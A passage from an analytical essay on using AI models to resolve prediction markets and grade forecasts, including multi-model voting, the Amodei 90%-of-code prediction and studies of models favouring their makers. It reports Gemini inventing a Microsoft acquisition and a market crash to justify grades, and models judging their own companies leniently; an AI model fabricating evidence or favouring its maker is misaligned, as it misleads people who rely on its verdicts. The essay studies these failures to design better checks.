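| GPT-4o, search version | 71.4% | 86.1% |

Only four markets separate the top three models, so their order means little. The search version of GPT-4o gave the same answer when asked again on 86% of the markets, yet it was the least accurate model. Consistent answers are therefore weak evidence of correct ones.

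The models may have seen some of the official outcomes. Wen and colleagues told them to use only information from before UMA's decision, but a search engine can still return later pages, and a model may use what it reads there. GPT-4o's results on PolitiFact's claims improved for a similar reason.

Many disputed markets also become easy to settle once the date has passed, because the objection was only that someone proposed an outcome before the event was decided. UMA (2025) reports that over 80% of disputes are of this kind. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) attribute more than half of the challenges they studied to premature proposals.

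The timing disputes could make a large difference to the results. DeepSeek's answers differed from the official outcome on 27 of the 259 markets, a match rate of 90%. If 80% of the markets were timing disputes and DeepSeek got all of those right, it matched the outcome on only 48% of the other 52. If half were timing disputes, it matched on 79% of the rest. These are guesses, since the two estimates of timing disputes don't come from Wen's sample, but they are probably closer than 90% to DeepSeek's accuracy on the real disagreements.

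### The suit that may not have been a suit

In some markets the official outcome was in doubt. Polymarket had a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. According to Protos' *Polymarket suitgate*, it would resolve yes if anyone photographed or filmed him in one between 22 May and 30 June. On 24 June he went to a NATO event in a jacket and trousers that seemed to be of the same fabric, and the BBC reported that he had swapped his fatigues for a "black suit". Wen and colleagues write that people who doubted it was a suit objected to the lack of a tie or a matching set, so people disagreed even about whether the clothes matched.

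In Polymarket's market on whether Zelenskyy wore a suit, someone proposed "yes", others disputed it, and the market resolved to "no" after more than a week of argument. By then, people had traded $242 million on it, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. A menswear expert told *Wired* that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit but most people wouldn't think of it as one. Both definitions are reasonable but give opposite answers, and further research into the clothes wouldn't settle which to use.

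Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* reports that the final "no" received 93% of the voting power. This is much weaker evidence than agreement among 93 of 100 independent judges, because voting power depends on tokens held, and the ten largest voters held the equivalent of about 30% of the usual turnout. Voters can also lose part of their stake for ending up on the losing side, so they have a reason to vote as they expect others to. Some traders accused the big holders of rigging the result. UMA's co-founder denied it, and The Defiant reported no proof. Either way, a test that uses the official outcome would mark a model wrong for answering "yes", even though that answer agrees with the BBC.

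The official outcome can also be plainly wrong. In March 2025, a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April had about $7 million in trades. It settled on "yes", although Liu and colleagues point out that no qualifying agreement existed. A model that correctly answered "no" would have been marked wrong.

Vague wording causes the same problem elsewhere. *It's Not on the House*, an article by the law firm Steptoe, describes how platforms differed in resolving markets on Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) covers a market on whether Polymarket would launch its American platform by the end of the year. The company had opened it to a small group of testers, and traders disagreed about whether that made it "live".

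Market creators can officially clarify their rules, but a podcast guest's prediction has no official clarifications. Nechepurenko found 1,549 of these clarifications on Polymarket, most of which came after the system had registered the question but before anyone had proposed an outcome. A resolver working from the original wording would therefore sometimes apply the wrong rules.

### Three models voting

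Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested whether a vote among three models makes fewer mistakes than a single model. The test used 1,189 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, an American exchange whose staff decide the outcomes. All the markets closed in May 2025 or later, so the models were unlikely to have learned the results in training. For each question, a search engine collected up to ten pages, none published more than a day after the resolution date, and all the models read the same pages. The models were DeepSeek V3, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and an OpenAI model that is named GPT-5 Nano in the text and GPT-4o in the results tables.

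| Method | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Always answering no | 59.0% |
| Llama alone | 81.2% |
| OpenAI's model alone | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek alone | 82.4% |
| Majority vote | 82.9% |
| Vote weighted by each model's stated confidence | 83.4% |
| Vote after a debate | 76.1% |

The weighted vote answered 12 more of the 1,189 questions correctly than DeepSeek alone. The gain is small for three times the work, and some of it could be due to chance, because the questions come from only 703 markets. For example, one market on which companies will go public becomes separate questions about Stripe and Klarna. When each market is counted once, independent voting was right on 81.9%, with an interval from 79% to 85%.

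Voting ought to help more than this. If three judges are each right 82% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are:

0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 = 0.914

The models fell well short of 91% because they tended to get the same questions wrong. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 means unrelated mistakes and 1 means mistakes on exactly the same questions. Llama was wrong on 19% of all the questions but on 77% of those that DeepSeek got wrong, so adding Llama's answer rarely corrected DeepSeek's mistakes.

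Kota's examples suggest that much of this came from the shared pages. One question asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of the comedy show *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. He did, but none of the ten pages mentioned it, and all three models answered no. Another asked whether the S&P 500, an index of American shares, would rise above 6,699.99 before 2026. It did, but every page was a forecast from 2023 or 2024, and all three models again answered no. The models had to answer yes or no, so they couldn't report that the pages didn't settle the question.

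To compare the models' reasoning, Kota gave them all the same evidence. A tracker doesn't need that comparison, so it could let each model run its own search. That would probably remove some shared errors but not all, because models can also misinterpret evidence in the same way. One question was whether the first big budget bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. The pages implied cuts of about $825 billion, but none confirmed that a bill had become law, and all three models treated the missing confirmation as a no.

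Changing the prompt makes agents' judgments a little more varied. In FutureSearch's test, the two Gemini agents with identical prompts disagreed on 70 questions, and each disagreed with the differently prompted agent on about 100. Using models from different companies may make judgments more varied still. Vass, Ward and Zintus-art (2025), researchers at Chainlink, a company that supplies outside data to blockchains, doubt that this will be enough. In *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, they argue that models increasingly share training data and may come to share biases.

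### Did debate make things worse?

Kota also had the models read each other's anonymised answers and reasoning, then answer again. This was about seven points less accurate than a simple majority vote. Kota attributes this to confident models with wrong answers persuading others to abandon right ones. Earlier research had found that debate improved models' arithmetic, where they can check each step of an argument. Kota suggests that debate fails here because interpretations of ambiguous evidence can't be checked step by step.

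Kota's figures don't support that explanation. The models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers after reading each other's reasoning. They dropped a right answer 45 times and a wrong one 43 times, a net loss of two. The debate version was already less accurate before the debate began. On the 1,002 questions where all three models agreed in its opening round, they were right 80.2% of the time. Unanimous answers in the simple vote, which should work the same way up to that point, were right 88.3% of the time.

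Those percentages imply about 198 wrong unanimous answers in the debate version's opening round and 114 in the simple vote. The difference of 84 is enough to account for the whole 81-question gap between the two methods. Something other than debate must have differed between the two runs, such as the prompts or the models' settings. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against debate, although it gives no reason to use it either.

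### Easy and hard subjects

Both Kota's and Chainlink's results varied a great deal by subject. In Chainlink's study, by Vass and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly judged 89.3% of 1,660 outcomes from Polymarket markets with more than $100,000 in trades each. Chainlink would like to sell this kind of service, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

| Subject | Kota's weighted vote | Chainlink's test |
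|---|---|---|
| Sport | 92.9% (269 questions) | 99.7% |
| Politics | 79.4% (311) | 84.3% |
| Cryptocurrency | 66.1% (59) | 85.0% |
| Companies | 58.0% (50) | not reported |

Chainlink's higher scores are not surprising, because popular markets get more press coverage and, as Kota notes, Chainlink didn't exclude outcomes that the model might have seen in training. But in both tests, scores were far higher for sport than for politics. A match ends at a known time and a league publishes the score. Vass and colleagues found that the system struggled when it had to count events or put them in order, such as when asked whether Elon Musk had tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in March.

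The cryptocurrency result probably has more to do with tools than with judgement. The price of bitcoin on a given day can be looked up, but a general search engine tends to return commentary and forecasts. UMA's experimental resolver, the Optimistic Truth Bot, writes a short program that fetches prices and match scores directly, and UMA reports 99.3% accuracy on markets about them. The bot's accuracy was 72%, leaving out cases where it was too early to tell, on markets about whether someone would say a particular word, where it has to find a recording and a decent transcript.

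UMA's bot was 78% accurate across more than 3,000 markets, and 95% accurate when markets whose correct answer was "too early" or a 50:50 split are excluded. A prediction tracker can't exclude such cases, because many public predictions have vague deadlines and the resolver has to recognise when it is too soon to judge. In a later post, UMA (2025) explains that a checking step rejects any answer when the market price gives the opposite outcome a probability of 85% or more. The bot's accuracy therefore depends partly on traders, and hardly any pundits' predictions have a market price to check against.

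The result for companies is the most worrying for anyone who wants to track business leaders. It comes from only 50 questions, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 44% to 71%. The vote after the debate got 68% of the same questions right. Each question came with written rules, but no method in the test did well.

### Two models grade the All-In hosts

The programmer behind the All-In site checked for bias by having models from rival companies grade the same predictions. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok-4.1 agreed on 89% of their right-or-wrong grades. Most of the hosts were right little more than half the time, so chance agreement would be about 50% and kappa roughly 0.78. When the two models disagreed, Grok was more likely to mark the prediction as wrong.

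This agreement is higher than many pairs of human judges reach, but it doesn't measure accuracy. When two judges give opposite answers to a right-or-wrong question, exactly one of them is correct. The models differed on 11% of the grades, so their average accuracy is at most 94.5%, which they would reach only if every shared grade were correct. Agreement gives no useful lower limit, because both models could be wrong on the same grades.

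The error rates in Kota's results imply that DeepSeek and Llama gave the same answer to about 91% of the questions, but each was right on only 81% or 82%. The All-In models might share more or fewer mistakes than those two. To find out, a person would have to check a sample of the grades, as FutureSearch's expert did.

GPT-5.1 and Grok-4.1 also worked from the same list of extracted predictions. If the extraction step drops a condition, as it did with David Sacks's forecast about iPhone upgrades, both models can reason soundly and still reach the same unfair verdict. The two models also graded the same number of political predictions "right". This is mildly reassuring about political bias, but the totals could match even if the models chose different predictions. For example, each could mark 50 predictions right with only 40 in common.

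Since Grok grades more harshly, anyone who chose the model after seeing both sets of grades could influence the results. a16z crypto, an investor in the field, describes a proposal that would prevent this in prediction markets. The market's creator would name the exact model version and prompt when the market opens, so traders could inspect them before betting. A tracker could easily do the same by publishing its model and prompt before grading anything. However, a frozen model keeps its faults, and better models will appear over a forecast of several years.

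### Passing doubtful cases to a person

Disagreements between models show which cases to escalate, even when the models' votes are not useful. Kota calculated how well this kind of escalation would have worked on the Kalshi questions. The table sorts the verdicts by whether the three models agreed and whether their average stated confidence was above or below the median of 0.91.

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
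|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 97.9% right (563 questions) | 75.4% right (415) |
| Two against one | 56.5% right (46) | 58.2% right (165) |

A system that accepted only unanimous, confident verdicts would settle 47% of the questions, get 12 of them wrong, and leave the remaining 626 questions for people to decide. Accepting every unanimous verdict would leave people only 211 questions but let through 114 errors. A majority vote on every question makes 203 errors, so having people check only the questions on which the three models disagree would miss more than half of them.

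Kota chose the confidence threshold after seeing the results and didn't test it on new questions, where it might do somewhat worse. The 47% also depends on the mix of subjects. People would presumably have to judge far more cases in a collection of remarks by company leaders than in one that includes 269 sports questions.

The whole system's accuracy depends on how often those people are right. If they were right on all 626 cases, 99% of the final verdicts would be correct. If they were right on 90% of them, about 94% would be. They receive the hard cases, on which human judges are most likely to disagree.

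FutureSearch used a cheaper version of the same idea, with a different model in place of the person. When a majority of the Gemini agents agreed on an answer, Opus sided with them 74% of the time. But Opus was given only the questions on which the Gemini agents had disagreed, so it could not correct mistakes they all made. Letting models answer "the evidence doesn't settle this", as UMA's bot can answer "too early", would flag some of those mistakes for a person to check. Kota also recommends this.

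The main expense is human time. FutureSearch's expert needed an average of 13 minutes per question, even with help from AI and clear questions. For a public figure with 300 claims to assess, having a model read them might cost between $9 and $90 at the prices Forethought assumed. If 53% then went to a person, as with Kota's stricter rule, the checking would take about 34 hours. A tracker should also have someone check a random sample of the verdicts the models were sure of, since nobody would otherwise have looked at those. Checking 100 takes about 22 hours, but one sample can cover every person on the site, and it gives the tracker an error rate to publish.

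## Are predictions about AI harder to judge?

Predictions about AI are harder to judge because people who agree on nearly all the facts can reach opposite verdicts, and because often only the company concerned knows the facts. Both problems affect a prediction that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made about computer code.

On 10 March 2025, Amodei said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that it may be writing essentially all of it within twelve months. The second prediction can hardly turn out wrong, because he only said "may". The first looks easy to check, because it has a number and a deadline, 10 September 2025.

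### Ninety per cent of which code?

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* works through the possibilities as they stood in October 2025. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, gave Amodei the benefit of the doubt and assumed he had meant only Anthropic's code. It still concluded that he was wrong, because AI was writing only about half of the lines that the company merged (added to code that other employees use). Other readings lead to other verdicts:

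| Reading | AI's share in autumn 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All code, everywhere | About 40%, or 20–25% of code in production (Claude's estimate) | Wrong |
| Merged lines, average across Anthropic | About 50% (Redwood's estimate) | Wrong |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Closer to 90% than 50% (Redwood's estimate) | Unclear |
| Merged lines, some Anthropic teams | About 90% on a minority of teams (Redwood's estimate) | Right |

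If the prediction only has to hold for some teams, it comes true easily, since one enthusiastic team would be enough. An example of a single engineer is even easier to find. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, said that Claude had written every line he had contributed in the previous thirty days, about 40,000 lines. Fortune (2026) reports that a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher had also stopped writing code by hand. Neither case is strong evidence about the average programmer.

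Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, gave the harshest verdict. For The Information's September 2025 column *Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out*, two reporters asked Claude how the prediction had held up. Claude gave it an F and called it "wildly off the mark", citing industry surveys. But the reporters had paraphrased the prediction as 90% of "all code", and Claude judged it on those terms. Amodei had said "the code", so Claude might have given a better grade if asked about Anthropic's code. The column also came out a few days before the six months were up, although a share of 40% would not have reached 90% in that time.

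Jessica Taylor, who grades AI predictions every year, marked this one "False in the relevant sense" in *2025 in AI predictions* because she didn't think the number of lines was a relevant measure. A reader commented that lines are a natural way to measure an amount of code. Someone, apparently Taylor, replied that a worldwide count means little because a script can generate endless lines, and that code merged at big technology companies would be a better measure. The reader then saw in the transcript that Amodei had been talking about jobs, and suggested "90% of economically useful code". The reader also doubted that Redwood's reading was the generous one, because AI might write a larger share of the code at companies that do routine work than at one building something new, though Anthropic has extra reasons to use its own product. Both thought Amodei was probably wrong, but they never settled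 what he had predicted.

In the transcript, Amodei spoke of being "not far from the world" in which AI writes 90% of the code, and he didn't limit this to Anthropic. An ordinary listener would probably have taken him to mean professional programming in general, and on that reading he was clearly wrong by September 2025.

Amodei disagreed. That September he said Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, a range in which the prediction could be either right or wrong. In a later conversation with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, he said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether this meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". Several articles reported only the stronger claim. An automated resolver searching the news that autumn would have found Amodei,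 who had better access to the evidence than any journalist, confirming his own prediction.

### Late or wrong?

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in mid-2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. Company leaders' figure of "90% or more" includes scripts and experimental code, according to a footnote. The two figures therefore correspond to different readings in the table.

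Anthropic calls its 80% figure conservative, partly because the lines it doesn't credit to Claude include some that ordinary software generated. Suppose Claude wrote 82 of every 100 merged lines, ordinary software generated ten and people typed eight. Excluding the software-generated lines, Claude's share would be 82/92, or 89%. Whether the prediction has come true could depend on how Anthropic classifies such lines, which outsiders can't see.

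News reports add to the confusion. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) and The Decoder (2026) covered the same publication, but The Decoder's headline puts the figure at "over 90". In October 2026, LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) covered the documents Anthropic filed before its stock market listing. The figure in that headline is for Claude's code, not the whole company's, and the headline doesn't include a counting method. A resolver that relied on headlines could date the 90% mark to mid-2026, October, or later.

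If the measure is merged lines at Anthropic, Amodei's prediction was wrong at its deadline and probably came true at least eight months late. In October 2025, Redwood guessed that it would come true 9 to 15 months after the original remark. The "more than 80%" figure came in the fourteenth month, so even Redwood, a critic of the prediction, may have been slightly optimistic.

A scorekeeper should record the verdict at the deadline and the delay separately. A company that had planned its hiring around the September date would have made an expensive mistake, but Amodei's prediction would have given a reader a better idea of where programming was heading than a prediction that 90% was decades away. One simple measure of the delay is the predicted time divided by the actual time. Six months divided by 14 is 0.43, so progress was less than half as fast as predicted. The verdict at the deadline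 still has to count, because otherwise anyone who predicts something inevitable gets full credit.

Redwood also estimated how much the miss should count against Amodei. It took "three to six months" to mean that his middle estimate was about 4.5 months, which implies a 65% chance that the prediction would come true within six months. The miss therefore had a 35% chance by his own forecast and wasn't very surprising. A forecaster gains one bit on another by giving twice the probability to what happened. The Redwood writer, who had predicted that it wouldn't happen, estimated a gain of a little over one bit on Amodei. For example, a sceptic who gave failure a 75% chance would have gained log₂(0.75/0.35), or 1.1 bits.

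Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) judges Amodei's prediction more favorably. The blog had saved it for a year, expecting to mock it, but concluded in March 2026 that AI might well be generating 90% or more of the lines of code written that day. Its only criticism was that Amodei had made the change sound too simple. In its view, AI mostly writes programs that nobody would otherwise have written. If people write as many lines as they did a year ago and AI writes ten times as many, AI's share is 10/11, or 91%.

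The blog's total was a guess, but Anthropic's figures support the same conclusion. The company says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If just under 20% of that code came from somewhere other than Claude, that would be nearly 1.6 times the engineer's entire daily output in 2024. AI could therefore write most of the code while people write as much as ever, so line counts alone don't show that Amodei's remark, read as a forecast about jobs, was right.

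Amodei has since made a similar prediction. In January 2026, according to Fortune, he said at Davos that the industry might be six to twelve months from AI handling most or all of software engineering from start to finish. The longer deadline falls in January 2027. Anthropic now also publishes a figure that sounds relevant, which Campbell (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. But the figure covers AI research and development, not software engineering, and "leads" doesn't mean the same as "handles". A tracker could avoid another argument by choosing its measure before the deadline.

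### Three assistants grade sixteen predictions

Dan Taylor-Watt, who writes a newsletter on media and AI, had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini grade his 16 predictions for 2025 for his *AI predictions 2025 report card*. He gave all three the same prompt, asking them to research events up to December 2025, and then added his own grades out of ten.

| Prediction for 2025 (shortened) | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Taylor-Watt |
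|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google will lead in AI video and world building | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Meta will bring AI images and video to the masses | 7 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI will rename ChatGPT "Chat" | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Amazon's assistant will become the default in many homes | 4 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Assistants will gain lasting memory | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Consistent characters in AI visuals will become trivial | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
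| Children's animation and online creators will lead adoption | 7 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Small models will spread and open source will close the gap | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Agents will spread but stay unreliable | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Assistants will get better at routing requests | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Smart glasses will become a battleground | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Microsoft or Amazon will buy a major AI startup | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
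| Breakthrough in reducing hallucinations | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| AI tools will become more collaborative | 8 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| The AI investment bubble will start to deflate | 5 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Debate about AI will become less polarised | 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| **Average distance from Taylor-Watt's grade** | **0.81** | **0.38** | **1.88** | |

Claude gave the same grade as Taylor-Watt 12 times out of 16. ChatGPT did so five times and Gemini six, but when Gemini's grade differed, it often differed by a lot.

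Gemini's worst miss was giving 10 out of 10 to the prediction about buying a startup, based on a purchase that never happened. It cited Microsoft buying a company called Synapse AI for $9.5 billion in November. When Taylor-Watt challenged it, Gemini replied that its search results about his predictions stopped in August 2025, so it had "to creatively extrapolate events" for the rest of the year. It had also made up a "Great AI Correction", a sudden 40% fall in the valuations of some AI companies, to justify a 9 for the bubble. Chatbots' explanations of their own mistakes are not very reliable, but this one fits the errors. Gemini apparently had no evidence for the months it was asked about, and it made up events instead of declining to answer.

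Every resolver faces this problem, because the events it judges come after the prediction and often after its training data ends. The problem is worse for AI predictions because new models and products appear so often that a judge even half a year out of date misses much of the evidence. A tracker can easily fix this by rejecting any verdict that doesn't link to a dated page, then having a program open the page and check that it mentions the event. If Microsoft had made a $9.5 billion purchase, for example, there would be thousands of such pages.

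Taking the middle of the three assistants' grades would have helped here, because it is on average 0.56 points from Taylor-Watt's grade, closer than ChatGPT's or Gemini's. For the startup prediction the middle grade is 1, so Gemini's invention doesn't affect it. But for the bubble prediction it is 7, two points above Taylor-Watt's, because Claude also graded it generously.

The comparison favours Claude for a different reason, which is that Taylor-Watt could see the assistants' grades and comments when he graded, and he wrote several times that he agreed with Claude. His overall grade was 6.8, the same as Claude's, but his 16 individual grades average only 6.1. That is strong evidence that Claude's answers influenced his. Claude's summary also mentions a mid-year grade of 5.8, so it had probably read an earlier assessment of the same predictions, as GPT-4o had found PolitiFact's verdicts.

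The assistants' grades can be compared with each other without using Taylor-Watt's. ChatGPT and Claude were 1.1 points apart on average, while Gemini was 1.8 points from ChatGPT and 1.9 from Claude. Gemini therefore differed most from the other two, but this evidence can't show whether Claude or ChatGPT was the better judge, because Taylor-Watt didn't write down his own grades first.

Grading most of the predictions also takes subjective judgment. Nobody can look up whether character consistency has become "trivial", and a grade of 7 could mean mostly true, true but late, or less dramatic than expected. ChatGPT and Claude both gave grades within a point of his on the two predictions with yes-or-no outcomes, the rename and the purchase.

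### People grading forecasts about AI

Forecasters struggle to grade even their own predictions, though they know what they meant. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario with many dated claims about how AI would develop. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group estimates that progress on the scenario's numerical measures was about 65% as fast as predicted, and that most of its other predictions were on pace.

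The 65% depends on how the group averaged. It first sorted the 15 numerical predictions into categories, which gave results between 58% and 66%. Averaging the predictions directly would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. The group preferred categories because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which it considers a weaker sign of progress than what the models can do. The choice is reasonable and the group disclosed the alternative, but a less scrupulous forecaster could have reported the 84%.

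One prediction has two grades because the group had published a faulty graph. The prediction was about the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as the group's model had predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as the graph showed. An outside grader should use the graph, since that is what readers saw, though the model's prediction is a better test of the group's method.

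Other entries contain both accurate and inaccurate predictions. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, though the scenario had predicted this for June. The scenario also put the leading company three to nine months ahead of the others, but the group now estimates the lead at zero to two months. A reader complained that the group hadn't named the leading company, which makes its grade for that prediction hard to check.

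The group also had trouble judging a prediction that shocking chatbot behaviour would become less extreme. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler". The scenario had excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoked, but Grok's behaviour was only partly provoked. The group called it a potential counterexample without settling the question, which was probably the best it could do.

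Taylor's list covers many more forecasters. She graded 12 predictions about 2025 and marked ten false (including verdicts such as "mostly false" and "likely false"), one partially correct and one correct. The correct one was AI critic Gary Marcus's prediction that no single AI system would complete more than four of a set of difficult tasks. These results don't show how often AI forecasts are wrong in general, because Taylor calls the list a convenience sample and notes that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect fast progress. She gave the verdict "False, but close" to a prediction that a model as good as OpenAI's o3 would run within 256 gigabytes of graphics memory by the third quarter of 2025, because a comparable model arrived one quarter late. A tracker that used only "right" and "wrong" would grade that prediction the same as one that missed by years.

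### Undefined terms and moving yardsticks

Taylor thinks "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) is becoming less useful as a term, and the predictions on her list support this. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet on AGI by the end of 2025, defining it as an algorithm that proves theorems in a proof assistant as well as he does. David Patterson saw "zero chance" of not having AGI by the end of 2026, by which he meant AI that can do all jobs. Andrew Critch gave a 75% chance that, by the end of 2028, AI will be able to replace people at lower cost in most jobs, weighted by power. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman expects AGI during the current presidential term, but doesn't define it in the quoted remark. An algorithm could meet Taelin's definition without being able to do a plumber's job, which Patterson's definition requires. A tracker that files all four predictions under "AGI"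 will therefore produce a meaningless comparison.

Some forecasters have found ways to make vague predictions easier to judge. The journalist Kevin Roose predicted that one or more companies would claim to have created AGI, which anyone can check from a press release. He also predicted that AI really would end people's monopoly on human-level intelligence, which is as hard to judge as other vague predictions. In a $1,000 bet on whether AI will have produced "interesting" mathematical research by the end of 2030, the two sides agreed that a named mathematician would decide, so the bet will be settled even though "interesting" is still vague.

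Numerical measures cause trouble of their own. At the start of 2025 a survey asked 421 people, most of them with some experience in AI, to forecast the year's results, and Epoch AI, a research group, analysed how they did. Their median forecasts were very close on some benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, they expected 40% and the best score was 40.7%. The outcomes themselves were less solid:

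- Epoch reported the best score on OSWorld, a test of using a computer, as 66.3%, then revised it to 72.6% after posting the analysis. Someone who had predicted 70% would have gone from wrong to right without anything new happening in 2025.
- The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion from medium to high. OpenAI dropped the category from its safety framework in April, so the organisers had to annul the question.
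- The result on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, was 1.13 against a forecast of 1.1. But it comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks. Epoch thinks models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher if someone had tested them.

OpenAI also decides its own risk ratings, so forecasters who estimated the chance that a rating would rise were partly predicting what the company would choose to announce. Some expected it to play down dangerous abilities. All three surviving ratings went up.

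Companies hold much of the other evidence too. AI Futures Project's best guess is that no company had trained a model with substantially more computing power than GPT-4.5 by the end of 2025, but the group stresses that it is extremely uncertain. A central forecast behind *AI 2027* is the date when the leading company will "internally develop" an AI programmer better than its best engineers, which by definition could happen before anyone outside knows. A resolver that finds no report of it should therefore annul the prediction or wait for more evidence. Redwood suggests that companies publish these figures in official documents and describe precisely how they counted, because its writer trusts those documents more than a chief executive's offhand remarks.

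### Models judging their own makers

A model could be asked to grade a prediction by the head of the company that made it, as when Claude grades Amodei, Grok grades Musk or ChatGPT grades Altman. Claude gave Amodei an F, which suggests that a model won't always protect its maker, but that is only one answer, and the case wasn't close (40% against 90%). Favouritism would have more effect when different readings of a prediction lead to different grades. Without misstating any facts, a judge inclined to help Anthropic could choose the reading that counts all useful code, on which Amodei has a reasonable case.

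*Corporate Loyalty* (2026) examines whether models play down controversies about the companies that made them. Each model's score is the difference between its treatment of stories about its own maker and stories about other companies, where 0 means equal treatment.

| Maker | Models tested | Favouritism towards the maker |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 3 | 0.130 to 0.183 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 0.048 to 0.133 |
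| Anthropic | 3 | 0.037 to 0.057 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 0.031 to 0.047 |
| Meta | 1 | 0.017 |

All 13 models favored their makers, and only Llama 4 Maverick's lean, towards Meta, was small enough to be due to chance. The differences between makers are larger than most of the leans. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, about six times that of GPT-5.5. Because the score is a gap, it doesn't distinguish between a model judging its own maker too leniently and judging the maker's rivals too harshly. Either would distort a table comparing company leaders.

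*Value Leakage* (2026) tested whether models favour their makers when forecasting AI progress, with mixed results. Researchers showed models a post about AGI, sometimes with a company tagged, and asked for the probability that language models would lead to AGI by 2035. A model that favoured its maker would give a higher probability when the post tagged that company. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 did not change their estimates when the post tagged OpenAI. Gemini gave a lower estimate when the post tagged Google, its maker, than when it tagged other companies.

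The favouritism also seems to depend on which model the judge is told it is. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) told some models their true identity and others a false one, then tested how strongly they associated companies and their chief executives with good or bad words. The models preferred the company that matched the identity they were given, with differences of more than one standard deviation. Associating a company with pleasant words is very different from misjudging a prediction, but the result suggests an easy check, which is to run the same judge on the same case under two or three identities and escalate any verdict that changes.

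Anthropic has used Claude to judge Claude. It asked various Claude models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had made a poor choice. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, decided whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Mythos Preview did best, with its idea preferred 64% of the time. To check for bias, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's choice had been good, and the judge preferred the models only about 20% of the time. This rules out a judge that always favors Claude, but not one that favors it by a few percentage points, since nobody knows what the correct percentage was. Having people, or another company's model, judge a sample of the same cases would be a stronger check.

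A tracker could use judges from several companies and escalate a case when a company's own model disagrees with its rivals' models. This can catch only biases that differ between models. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models tend to favour AI. When models mentioned AI in advice on investments, careers or startups, they usually ranked it first. Changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised the salary they predicted by about 10%. A panel that shares this bias could agree on a lenient verdict for a prediction of rapid AI progress, particularly when the judges have to estimate a figure they can't look up.

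But the bias may not always run that way. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) compares models' attitudes to advice from software and from people, and finds that they don't consistently favour either. Earlier research cited in the paper found that models can express one attitude when asked directly and show another indirectly through their answers, so asking a model whether it is biased towards AI is a poor test.

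The name-swapping test suggested for political slant would be more informative for a tracker, with the same prediction attributed to Amodei, a rival's chief executive and an unknown professor. It would work best on obscure remarks, because a model will probably recognise the 90% prediction under any name, and its training data may include several verdicts on it.

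## How do errors change a person's score?

A resolver that makes mistakes equally often in both directions pulls every hit rate towards 50%. Accurate speakers look worse than they are and inaccurate ones look better, but their ranking tends to stay the same. If the mistakes fall more heavily on one speaker than another, they can rank the worse forecaster higher. But in a record of 50 or 100 predictions, luck often changes a score more than the resolver's mistakes do.

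### Errors that fall equally

Suppose a speaker is truly right on a share p of their predictions, and the resolver gives the wrong verdict at rate e whatever the truth is. It correctly credits p(1 − e) of the predictions and wrongly credits (1 − p)e, so the share it marks right is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p(1 − 2e) + e

Suppose Ruth Calder is right 70% of the time and a rival columnist 50% of the time. The table uses error rates of 5%, roughly the rate for FutureSearch's system on clear questions, and 17%, the rate for Kota's majority vote.

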